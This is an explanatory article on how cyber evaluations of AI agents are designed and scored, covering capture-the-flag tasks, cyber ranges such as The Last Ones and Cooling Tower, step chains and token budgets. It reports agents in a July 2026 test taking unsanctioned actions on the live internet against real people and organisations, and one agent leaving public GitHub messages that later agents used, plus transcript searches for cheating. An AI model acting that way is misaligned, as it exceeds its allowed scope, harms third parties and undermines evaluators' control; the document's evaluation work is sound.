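# Comparing AI agents across cyber ranges: test design, run allocation and validity

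## What a cyber evaluation of an AI agent is

A cyber evaluation of an AI agent is a controlled test of how well an AI system can attack computers without human help. Evaluators build a target, have the system attack it and record how far it gets. Some targets are single vulnerable programs, and others are simulated company networks with many machines. Governments and AI developers use the results to judge how much a model could help an attacker and how fast that is changing.

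The model in such a test is a large language model, a program that reads and produces text. It handles text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. A model can write a command but cannot execute it without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffold together make up an agent. Evaluators measure the agent, though press coverage usually names the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI systems since 2023, refined the instructions and tools around one leading model without changing the model itself. Its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

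### One run from start to finish

A run is one attempt by one agent, from a fresh start, at one task or simulated network. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 runs, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a short string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable system. An agent that returns the flag has, in principle, overcome whatever protected it.

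The run starts with two messages. In the system message, which was 144 words long in this case, AISI's researchers told the model that it had to work without a user's input, that it was operating a Linux machine through a scaffolding program, and which tools it had. They also instructed it to be rigorous, creative and tenacious. The second message sets the objective. AISI keeps its real task prompts private but has published synthetic ones in the same style. One of these names a remote machine and states that the agent can reach a service on it only over the network. It also points to a copy of the service's source code and gives the format of the flag, but leaves the agent to find the weakness.

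The model then writes a reply, which can contain private reasoning, visible commentary and a call to a tool. AISI supplied five tools: a command line, a Python interpreter, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and one for submitting the flag. If the first reply is a command to print the source code, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the conversation so far, without its own earlier private reasoning, and writes the next command, perhaps an ordinary request to the service to see how it responds. This loop often continues for hundreds of messages. Whenever a reply contains no tool call, the scaffold inserts a stock message urging the model to continue. Researchers call this alternation of reasoning and action ReAct, and AISI treats it as a minimal scaffold.

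A run in this set-up ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, when the conversation exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), or when the model had used 2.5 million tokens, whichever came first. AISI put no limit on submissions, so a wrong guess only used up tokens. Stopping rules differ from one evaluation to the next. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used a scaffold that replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary once it passes 130,000 tokens, so a run can continue past the context window. Their token budget, the most text a model may use in one run, includes both what the model reads and what it writes.

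A program scores a capture-the-flag run by comparing the submitted string with the hidden one, and the run passes or fails. Repeated runs give a pass rate. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that this rate does not show why a run failed. To find out, someone has to read the transcript, the full log of instructions, commentary, commands and outputs. In at least 30% of its runs, one of the nine models kept repeating that it could not comply with the request, mostly by typing its refusal into the tool for submitting flags. Those runs automatically scored zero, the same as runs that failed for lack of skill.

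### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

A challenge of this sort, or narrow task, is a self-contained problem that tests one skill. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's current suite has 95 of these tasks in four difficulty tiers. They cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI grades difficulty by the experience a human would need. The tiers rise from technical non-expert to apprentice (less than a year of experience), practitioner, and expert (typically more than ten years).

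The advantages of short, separate tasks are that a program can grade them, an evaluator can run hundreds in the brief period before a model's release, and human experts can be timed on the same tasks. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its suite and estimated times for the rest. These times are used to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model can complete at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 80% success and 2.5 million tokens per task.

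Real intrusions do not look much like capture-the-flag exercises. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, described the typical capture-the-flag environment as a handful of Linux containers (small isolated software environments) on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other. It has few false leads and little need to explore. Much of what an intruder does in a real network is tedious searching that competition players would not enjoy, and Ghanem argued that this searching is among the most informative things to test. He attributed the format's habits to entertainment and teaching. Each defect could be repaired separately, but AISI chose to build new environments instead.

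A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an agent pursues an attack objective. The agent may have to backtrack, or use something it learned in one part of the network in another part, and success can mean achieving an effect such as getting data out rather than finding a planted string. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of cyber tests for AI agents, separates discrete challenges from ranges on similar grounds. A range's designers divide the intended attack into ordered actions called steps. AISI's two established ranges are The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

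Understanding range results requires some network vocabulary. An intruder begins with initial access, a first foothold such as control of one employee's computer. AISI's ranges give the agent this access at the start because, Ghanem explained, attackers have many ways to get it and AISI wants to know what an agent does next. Inside the network, the intruder looks for credentials, which are passwords, keys and other proofs of identity. With them it can log in to more machines (lateral movement) or gain greater rights on a machine it already controls (privilege escalation). Many organisations manage their Windows computers and user accounts centrally as a "domain". A domain administrator has authority over the whole domain, so an intruder with that account more or less controls the network. An industrial control system is the set of computers that operates physical equipment such as pumps and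 valves. Larger organisations employ a security operations team to watch for signs of intrusion and respond, for instance by disconnecting a machine.

Ranges are expensive to build, so there are few of them. AISI does not calculate time horizons from its ranges because two environments are too few, whereas the narrow suite has many tasks with human completion times. Evaluators use both kinds of test because narrow tasks allow broader measurement, while ranges more closely resemble an actual attack.

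### From separate skills to a chain

Suppose that an attack has ten steps, that an agent succeeds at each of them 90% of the time, and that the outcomes are independent, meaning that success or failure at one step does not alter the odds at another. The chance of completing the whole attack is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An agent that looks dependable on every skill would still fail nearly two-thirds of its attempts at the whole chain. At 32 steps, the same calculation gives a success rate of about 3%. This is the basic reason not to infer a chain's success rate directly from the success rates of its parts.

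For models released up to October 2025, AISI found that agents struggled with challenges requiring success at several stages. Difficult individual steps are enough to explain this result without any compounding of failures across stages. The chart in the AISI report covers the first three of nine flags in one range and shows how models did on each flag in isolation. Success was already low on the second and third flags.

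The assumption of independence is doubtful, because an agent that issues a faulty command usually reads an error message and can try something else within the same run. If every step allowed one retry with a fresh 90% chance, the success rate per step would rise to 99% and the rate for all ten steps to about 90%. In practice, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions improved performance on all five benchmarks in their main experiment, but these covered software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and they left their cyber data out of that analysis.

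However, a retry is seldom independent of earlier attempts, because the agent's mistakes remain in the conversation that it reads before each new command. An agent that has misidentified a machine may keep relying on that error, and a second attempt based on it may be worth very little. In transcripts that AISI examined, one model got stuck issuing repetitive commands, and on unsolved tasks three models used between 20% and 60% of their messages to claim that the task was impossible, ask for more information or instruct a user who was not there. The scaffold's stock prompts to continue then cluttered the context further. The newest model from each of the two developers showed almost none of this behaviour, so how far errors persist depends on the model and has probably changed since.

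Dependence between steps can move the chain's success rate far above or below the reference figure of 35%, even if each of the ten steps still succeeds in 90% of runs. The chain succeeds 90% of the time if the same tenth of runs fails at every step. It never succeeds if every run fails at exactly one step, with the failures spread evenly over the ten.

Multiplying success rates on individual steps can badly mispredict how often a model completes a whole chain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved expert-level narrow tasks 73% of the time and completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. If each of the 32 steps had been as hard as an expert task and independent of the others, the model would have completed the chain less than once in 20,000 attempts. Presumably many of the steps are easier than that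 and retries help, but nobody can tell from the two scores alone how much each contributes, so evaluators have to run the chain to find out how often a model completes it.

### What evaluators compare, and for whom

A score of 3 in 10 means little on its own, so evaluators compare it with other results. The simplest comparison is between two models on one range. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16, each over ten runs with up to 100 million tokens. Because the network was the same, the gap is evidence about the agents, provided that the scaffold, token budget and starting position (the access and credentials an agent has when a run begins) were also the same.

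Evaluators also run one model on two ranges, typically to learn how a new range they have built relates to an old one. A difference in scores may come from the difficulty of the networks, the skills they require, or chance. In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on an existing range and a new one, for a total of 122 runs. The exercise is now better known from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), because in ten of the runs agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations.

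Outside the laboratory, the most important comparison is between a test result and a real attack, and the evaluator controls only the test. AISI concluded from its April 2026 tests that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. AISI declined to extend the claim to well-defended systems because its ranges had no active defenders and an agent was not penalized for setting off alerts.

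AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes searching transcripts for cases where models had cheated. AISI and CAISI have also worked together, for example to assess the cyber capabilities of the model Kimi K3. Developers give the institutes access to models, sometimes before release and sometimes with protective filters switched off, and publish their own cyber results. Contractors supply much of the infrastructure. In a testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits that security company with designing and building its ranges. Another security company, Irregular, worked with AISI on the effect of larger token budgets.

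The decisions that the results inform vary accordingly. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the purpose of testing in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* as finding weaknesses in time for developers to fix them before release. AISI tracks the pace of progress to inform how governments prepare, and works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses. Ghanem expected ranges modelled on high-risk systems to inform regulation and large policy decisions, and close observation of agents' strengths and weaknesses to produce advice for defenders. Running successive models on the same range under the same conditions is enough to track progress. But a regulator or a company with its own security operations team needs to know how far a result applies to defended networks, where there is the least evidence.

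## How a cyber range is designed

The designers of a range decide how large the network is, where the agent starts, whether a way through exists and what the agent has to achieve. These choices affect both how often agents succeed and what can be concluded from a success or a failure. A longer attack is harder, for example, but it makes the results less informative if agents fail before they reach the part that the designers most wanted to test. AISI had this problem with its range Cooling Tower.

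### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In both of AISI's established ranges, the attack is a chain through machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange in sequence, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. The Last Ones has about 20 machines spread over four subnets (sections of a network that can be isolated from one another). Its 32 steps run from reconnaissance (finding out what is on the network) to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. AISI calls the most significant points along the way milestones. CAISI (2026), which tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones with AISI, noted that the range has a planted path, a route to the objective that the designers built in deliberately.

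Cooling Tower has far fewer steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The range includes both ordinary information technology (IT) and industrial systems, known as operational technology. In April 2026, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed to complete the range. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because the model had got stuck in the IT sections.

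An agent attempts a late step in a chain only in the runs where it has passed the earlier ones. If two of ten runs get beyond the IT sections, the evaluators have ten observations of IT skill but only two of industrial skill. If no run gets that far, they have no observations of industrial skill. Until a later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower in AISI's tests, scores on that range mostly measured ordinary network intrusion.

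One remedy is to start some runs further along, with the access and information that a successful attacker would have by that point. SpecterOps, which built AISI's ranges, lets its customers test specific obstacles separately or run a whole scenario. Ten late starts give ten observations of the industrial part, but they don't show whether the agent could have reached it, or whether it would have collected what it needed along the way. An evaluator who wants to know both has to do runs from the beginning as well.

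### The network and the starting position

Ghanem pointed out that an agent can quickly scan a flat network and see everything on it, so going from ten machines to a hundred gives the agent a longer list but little more to work out. If firewalls divide the network into sections, the agent sees only one part and has to take over a machine there before it can see the next. Success on a divided network is therefore some evidence of planning over a long run, while success on a flat network might show only that the agent can pick the weak machine from a list.

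The contents of the machines matter too. Ghanem wanted Windows computers in AISI's ranges because corporate networks use them, and he wanted clues spread across the network, such as a document in one section that reveals how another is built. He also wanted false leads, which require no extra technical skill but use up part of an agent's token budget if it follows them. Attackers in real companies also spend effort on discoveries that lead nowhere, so a range without false leads probably makes agents look more efficient than they would be elsewhere.

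Granting an agent initial access to the network, as AISI does, removes part of the attack from the test. This makes the range easier and every result conditional on that access. When Ghanem described AISI's ranges in February 2025, the institute also did not test whether an agent could make use of the network's human users once inside. A completed run therefore shows what an agent can do with machines and accounts once it has access. An agent that starts with an employee's password can also skip the search for one, so two ranges with identical networks can differ a good deal in difficulty if their designers provide different passwords.

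### Planted paths, other routes and hints

A planted path makes failure easier to interpret, because evaluators know that a solution exists. This holds only if the path works and the agent is given a correct description of the task. In AISI's comparison of two ranges in July 2026, the prompt was wrong in some runs, and the agents concluded that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI lists this among the reasons some agents targeted real people and organisations, although others did so with correct instructions. It is now adding checks that a task is correctly specified and that the intended path solves it.

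Real networks don't come with this guarantee. A well-maintained network may contain no usable route from a given starting position, and an intruder has to judge when to give up. Success on a planted path shows that an agent can find and follow a route where one exists, but not how often such routes exist in real companies. In an April 2026 datasheet, SpecterOps states that its scenarios use attack paths from its staff's work for clients, which it calls its "greatest hits". If so, real companies have had these paths, but the collection includes only attacks that worked and would leave out any client whose network withstood attack.

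The number of routes affects difficulty even when each route stays the same. Suppose that an agent has a 20% chance of getting through any one route, that the outcomes are independent, and that it has enough tokens to try every route. With a single route it reaches the objective in 20% of runs. With three routes, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

The real gain is probably smaller, because an agent's weaknesses tend to recur across routes and it has a limited number of tokens. Extra routes also make successes harder to compare. Two agents that reach the same objective by different routes have shown different skills, and if one route bypasses ten of the intended steps, the number of steps completed no longer measures how far an agent got.

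Designers do not always know every route through their own range. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, holds that an unintended solution can mean a test is not measuring what its evaluators think it is, whether or not the model understood that it was departing from their intent. This seems right but incomplete for ranges. An overlooked weakness of a kind that real networks have is a fair target, because finding it takes relevant skill. But a weakness in the software that hosts the range has no counterpart in a company's network, so exploiting it shows little about an agent's ability to attack companies.

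The prompt can also shorten an attack. If it names the vulnerable machine, the agent doesn't have to search for it, and if it describes the weakness, the agent doesn't have to discover it. A success with both hints is therefore evidence only that the agent can exploit the weakness. Evaluators sometimes give hints on purpose. In what Ghanem called task-based probing, a person works with an agent on a hard task and suggests things to try between its commands. This gives a qualitative idea of how close the agent is to solving the task alone, which a failure without hints would not.

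Prompts also limit what agents may do. In the July test, AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the open internet against others or to avoid social engineering, which is deceiving people to gain access. It explained that such instructions had not previously seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. Adding them rules out some routes, which may lower the completion rate. Evaluators have good reason to accept this, even though the result then reflects only what an agent can do within rules that a criminal would ignore.

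### Defences and the final objective

Some automated defences only record suspicious activity. This monitoring does not make the range harder, but it lets evaluators see whether a real security team would have been warned. Ghanem thought an agent's ability to evade monitoring was probably the first thing he would want to check, and he considered the lack of good monitoring a major weakness of capture-the-flag tests. Penalising alerts, for instance by ending the run at the third one, does make the range harder, because an agent that had been trying every way in would have to choose which attempts were worth the risk of an alert.

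Other automated defences block programs or lock accounts. They follow the same rules in every run, so evaluators can still compare agents. Human defenders are closer to what a large organisation has. They can investigate an odd login, disconnect a machine before the attacker reaches it, and adapt. But their skill and attention vary, so evaluators need more runs to tell whether an agent succeeded through skill or because the defender was tired. AI defenders could be used for hundreds of runs without tiring, but the score would then depend on both models, and upgrading the defender could make the attacker look worse. In April 2026 AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time incident response. It did so partly because it expected undefended ranges to soon stop separating the strongest models, a problem known as saturation. Experiments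 have since begun to test how much difference active defenders make.

The final objective determines where the attack ends and therefore which skills the test covers. If a run ends when the agent opens a protected file, it does not show whether the agent could have got the file out of the network. An objective of full takeover requires broad control, which many real thefts do not need. For industrial systems, Ghanem suggested emulating part of the hardware that controls machinery, to see whether an agent can affect it. Such a test can show that the agent's commands had the intended effect on the controller, but not whether the plant's safety equipment and operators would have prevented the damage, unless the designers simulate them too.

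### Steps and human time

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how far an agent got before it failed, so designers define checkpoints in advance and count how many it reaches. They can divide the same work into few checkpoints or many. For example, "take control of the file server" could be one checkpoint, or it could be four: find the server, find its weakness, exploit it and obtain an administrator's password. An agent that stops after finding the weakness reaches none of the server's checkpoints in the first version and two in the second.

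AISI's own results show how badly a step can serve as a unit of work. The later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, AISI reported. Suppose that every step in both ranges was equally hard for the model and independent of the others. A completion rate of 60% over 32 steps implies a success rate of about 98.4% per step, the 32nd root of 0.6. Seven such steps would then succeed together about 89% of the time:

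0.984⁷ ≈ 0.89

The calculation predicts about nine completions in ten runs, but only three runs were completed. Even with so few runs, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Either the steps of Cooling Tower were much harder on average, or their outcomes were far from independent. In either case, the number of steps is a poor guide to the difficulty of a range.

Steps within one range also differ. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model tested, then kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and stalled. AISI acknowledged that one cannot tell from such a record whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep planning over a long attack. Differences between steps also make averages harder to interpret. In tests that CAISI reported, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi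 K3 step 17, and the most capable American models step 28.5. In steps, the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is almost twice the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but it could represent more or less than twice the work.

Human time is meant to be a better unit. The 20 hours for The Last Ones come to about 37 minutes per step, though this average hides the same unevenness. The 20 hours are also an estimate, and even measured times have problems. AISI warned that other experts might have been faster or slower than those it timed on its narrow tasks, and it has only a few human timings for the six tasks of eight hours or more. Timing five experts for 20 hours each would take 100 hours of skilled labour for one range, and none of them could provide a fresh timing of the same network afterwards.

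Competition records are a cheaper source of human solve times. According to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, Cybench rates the difficulty of its 40 hacking-competition tasks by how long the first human team took to solve each one, which ranges from 2 minutes to 25 hours. That team was the fastest of those competing, and several people may have shared the work, so its time doesn't show how long one typical expert would need. The times may still put the tasks in roughly the right order. A custom range has no competition history, so its designers have to pay for human timings or rely on expert judgement.

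### Building a range and running copies of it

Cyber ranges existed long before language-model agents, but AISI found that the available ones did not suit its purpose. Their largest market, according to Ghanem, is human training. A training range often demonstrates or tests a single vulnerability, and its designers limit the possible actions so that the learner has little doubt about what to do. This suits teaching, but in an evaluation it removes the open-ended exploration that makes a corporate network difficult to attack. An agent could do well on a series of such lessons without being able to decide for itself where to look. SpecterOps, by contrast, advertises as a strength that it built its ranges to challenge experienced professionals. This does not contradict AISI's finding, because a range can challenge professionals and still leave the method open, as SpecterOps claims its ranges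 do.

Ghanem found other existing ranges too closely fitted to the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s. Software that generates ranges automatically can combine a stock of vulnerabilities into many different paths, but it has trouble producing a coherent network in which a clue in one place explains something elsewhere. Someone has to design such a network as a whole, and the people with the skills to do this are mostly busy defending real systems.

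Cyber ranges also need more demanding infrastructure than narrow tasks, which can run in containers. AISI decided against adding firewall-like controls to its container system because running operating systems other than Linux and monitoring the network realistically would still have been difficult. According to Ghanem, it instead ran powerful physical servers, each hosting a set of virtual machines (complete simulated computers). This lets AISI configure the network almost freely and run outdated, vulnerable software fairly safely.

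Each run needs its own fresh copy, because an agent changes passwords, leaves files behind and sometimes breaks things. Ten simultaneous runs on a network the size of The Last Ones require about 200 machines. SpecterOps also sells hosting for many simultaneous copies of a range. Fresh copies do not keep runs separate if the agents share something outside those copies. In the July incident, one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. Resetting the virtual machines would not have removed those messages, so the later runs did not have the fresh start that a comparison requires.

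### FrontierCyber: real systems without a planted path

Irregular, the company that worked with AISI on token budgets, added multi-stage scenarios to its single-task tests, partly because recent models were solving most of the single tasks, according to *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes another suite, in which the targets are real products, including phones, databases and browsers. These products have no planted vulnerabilities, and Irregular does not tell the agent where to look. The suite is broader than a set of cyber ranges, since many of its challenges involve one device or program. Irregular lists attacks that move across several machines and services as a future extension.

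A FrontierCyber challenge has three components. The environment is the system under attack. The objective is a fixed outcome, such as reading a protected message or keeping access after a phone restarts. The configuration covers the starting position, tools, information and token or time budget. Irregular verifies success with a hidden value that becomes visible only once the agent achieves the outcome. This value is still a flag, which shows that the main problem with capture-the-flag tests is how little an agent may have to do to reach the flag.

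A single setting can change what a success means. In one challenge, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code inside a browser by exploiting a flaw in the JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which confines code from web pages. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* states that a complete attack on a normally configured browser would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

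Without a planted path, nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, or whether it has a solution that any agent could find. Irregular therefore predicts difficulty from features such as the system's complexity, how much security scrutiny it has already had, the starting privileges and the likely length of the attack. For a phone or router, it starts with the closest software it can rate and adjusts that rating for the device, the objective and the entry point. It then sorts challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and after the runs it compares its predictions with the models' results. The predictions seem rough. Across the 226 challenges in the GPT-6 Astra assessment, both models Irregular compared solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. Irregular accepts that individual ratings can be wrong and draws conclusions from the whole suite, which helps with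 random errors but would not correct a consistent bias in its ratings.

FrontierCyber has no ordered steps to count, so Irregular plants markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a web browser should not be able to find out which other apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model working through the browser, the model has probably obtained information that the browser should not be able to access. Experts review such partial findings with help from an AI grader, which Irregular calibrates against their judgements. Much of this work has no equivalent on a range with a planted path, because the designers already know what progress looks like.

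Real products also change. Vendors fix flaws, and researchers publish new ones that a model can then look up. Irregular takes a snapshot of the challenges, software versions and scoring rules in use at a given time, and it compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time. It would not compare one model's June run with another's September run even if the snapshot were identical, because flaws unknown in June might be public by September. AISI, by contrast, plots models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview on a single chart for The Last Ones. A simulated network with a planted path stays the same until its designers change it, and AISI can keep the solution private.

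## How compute budgets and test conditions change the result

Evaluators may test a newer model on the same simulated network but give it more tokens, a better scaffold or different internet access, and any of these can change its score. A result such as 3 completions in 10 runs therefore describes a model's performance under particular conditions, which many publications don't report. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources of benchmark results, mostly on subjects other than cyber, and found no token budget in 42 and no time limit in 47.

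### How an agent uses up its tokens

Because the model rereads the conversation before each command, reading soon takes up most of its token budget. Suppose that every command and its output add 1,000 tokens to the conversation. After n commands, the model has processed about

1,000 × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. That comes to about 2.5 million after 70 commands and 20 million after 200, so eight times the budget buys less than three times as many commands. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated how many tokens agents used within the turn limits of SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. (A turn is one reply from the model.) Limits of 50 and 250 turns corresponded to about 473,000 and 16 million tokens, which is 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

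After 200 commands, the agent in this example would also have filled a context window of 200,000 tokens. If the run ended there, as runs did in the AISI set-up described earlier, raising the budget from 20 million to 50 million tokens would change nothing. Summarising older messages (context compaction) lets the run continue and limits how many tokens the agent rereads with each command. But a summary may omit a password, or the fact that the agent has already searched a machine. If only one of two agents has compaction, their scores are hard to compare even at the same token budget.

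### Success rates at larger budgets

Evaluators can show the effect of the budget by plotting success against tokens used. For a set of runs, the height of the curve at t tokens is

S(t) = (runs that succeeded within t tokens) / (all runs)

One set of runs with a cap of 50 million tokens also gives the success rate at every smaller budget, so nobody has to repeat the test at 2.5 million or 10 million. This assumes the agents would have behaved the same way under a smaller cap, which may be false if the prompt includes their remaining token count.

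AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a joint study with Irregular, published in March 2026. Each organisation ran part of its private test suite on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used some form of compaction. The newer models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically set, while the older ones gained less. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published a few months later, reports the same share of tasks needing at least 10 million tokens, and adds that the latest models scored higher with more than 100 million. In a suite of 71 tasks, 8% is about six tasks.

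In the joint study, each doubling of AISI's token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For example, AISI says a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That budget increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over five points. At the same rate, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the five after that another 100 million. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

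McFadyen and colleagues included AISI's cyber results in a wider analysis. The cyber data covered ten models on the 71 narrow tasks, with five runs per task and a cap of 50 million tokens, and five models on The Last Ones, with a cap of 100 million. They measured how fast each success curve rose over the second half of its token budget, and classed growth as weak if it was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth was still above this threshold for all ten models on the narrow tasks and for three of the five on The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level of success and Mythos Preview at a high one.

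This threshold is easy to pass because two late successes in 355 runs (five on each of 71 tasks) are enough to count as continued growth. The tasks that no agent solved with fewer than 10 million tokens are better evidence that large budgets matter.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared newer models with older ones on reach (how many tasks a model solves in at least two of its five runs), reliability (how often it solves a task within its reach) and efficiency (how few tokens it writes when solving those tasks). On the narrow cyber tasks, newer models did better on all three, and the gains in reach and reliability were largest on hard tasks. On the other benchmarks, efficiency improved less consistently. These are averages, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

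### Runs that reach the cap

Statisticians call an observation censored if it ends before the event of interest has happened. A run that reaches its token cap is censored because it shows only that the agent had not succeeded yet. Suppose evaluators do ten runs with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, two end early because the agent gives up, and five reach the cap. The completion rate at 10 million tokens is 30%. With a larger cap, it could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how many of the five capped runs would have succeeded.

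The five censored runs can be counted as failures when measuring how often the agent succeeds within 10 million tokens, but not when judging whether it has the skill. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 20 million would have produced no completions, whether a model was close to finishing or had no prospect of it. The number of steps each agent reached would have given some indication of how close it was, but not a completion rate.

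Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the token cap. McFadyen and colleagues ran non-cyber tests without telling models whether their answers were right. About a third of runs on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, used up their tokens, compared with only 8% on SWE-Bench Pro. The other runs ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and a larger budget would probably have helped little. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by recording why each run ended.

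Success is easier to interpret than failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that when an AI system completes a task, this proves it can do at least that much. AISI applies similar reasoning to success rates. If the rate is still rising with more tokens when the test stops, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is right about the effect of extra tokens, but an agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs may have been lucky, so its true success rate can be lower than 30%. The bound also applies only to the tested configuration. A public version of the same model with its safeguards on may achieve less.

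### Effects on time horizons

A fixed token cap is more likely to limit agents on long tasks than on short ones. AISI studied 78 of its own narrow tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens with which any tested agent had succeeded to the time a skilled human needs. Longer tasks required more tokens, roughly following a power law, with tokens proportional to human time raised to an exponent that AISI puts at about 0.7 to 1.0. At those exponents, a one-hour task would need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

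AISI also gives a rule of thumb: a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. These figures rise much faster than the exponent implies, so they are best treated as rough orders of magnitude. AISI says there is a lot of variation around the trend. Under either the rule of thumb or the exponent, a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine how far a model's time horizon extends.

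When AISI raised the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate of the best models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. If an evaluator had tested that model at the smaller cap one month and the larger cap the next, the unchanged model would have appeared to improve sixfold.

The pace of progress also depends on the token cap, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend at 50 million tokens was about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Each range describes the pace of progress only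 for users who spend that many tokens per task.

The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the 2-hour one because AISI has few tasks of that length and few human timings for them. The finding that measured horizons increase with larger budgets seems well supported, but the exact size of the increase is not.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 100 million tokens can spend them on one run or divide them among ten runs of 10 million each. A long run gives the agent time to explore and correct mistakes. Short runs give it several fresh starts, which helps if it tends to commit itself early to a wrong idea. If each short run succeeds with probability p and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

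1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If each short run has a 5% chance of success, ten independent short runs have about a 40% chance of at least one success, which is better than a single long run with a 30% chance. If each has a 2% chance, the figure falls to about 18%, which is worse than the long run. On The Last Ones, the ten short runs would have produced no completions for any model AISI had tested, because each would have stopped far below 30 million tokens.

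McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on their five non-cyber benchmarks. At the largest budgets, averaged over models, splitting the tokens among ten runs helped on all five. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro it rose only from 67% to 70%, and short runs overtook a long one only once the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the tokens, and on TerminalBench Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

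Cyber ranges probably behave more like the software benchmarks, because progress depends on the access and information an agent has gained in a live system. A fresh start discards both and restores the network to its original state, which no real attacker can do. Ten short runs therefore model an attacker who tries ten similar companies better than one who is determined to get into a single company.

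### Equal tokens, equal cost or equal time

Suppose two agents each have ten runs on the same range and would eventually complete it in eight. Agent A's successful runs finish after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 million tokens. Agent B takes the same route but needs three times as many tokens, so its successful runs finish after 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24 and 27 million. Under a cap of 10 million tokens, A completes the range eight times and B twice.

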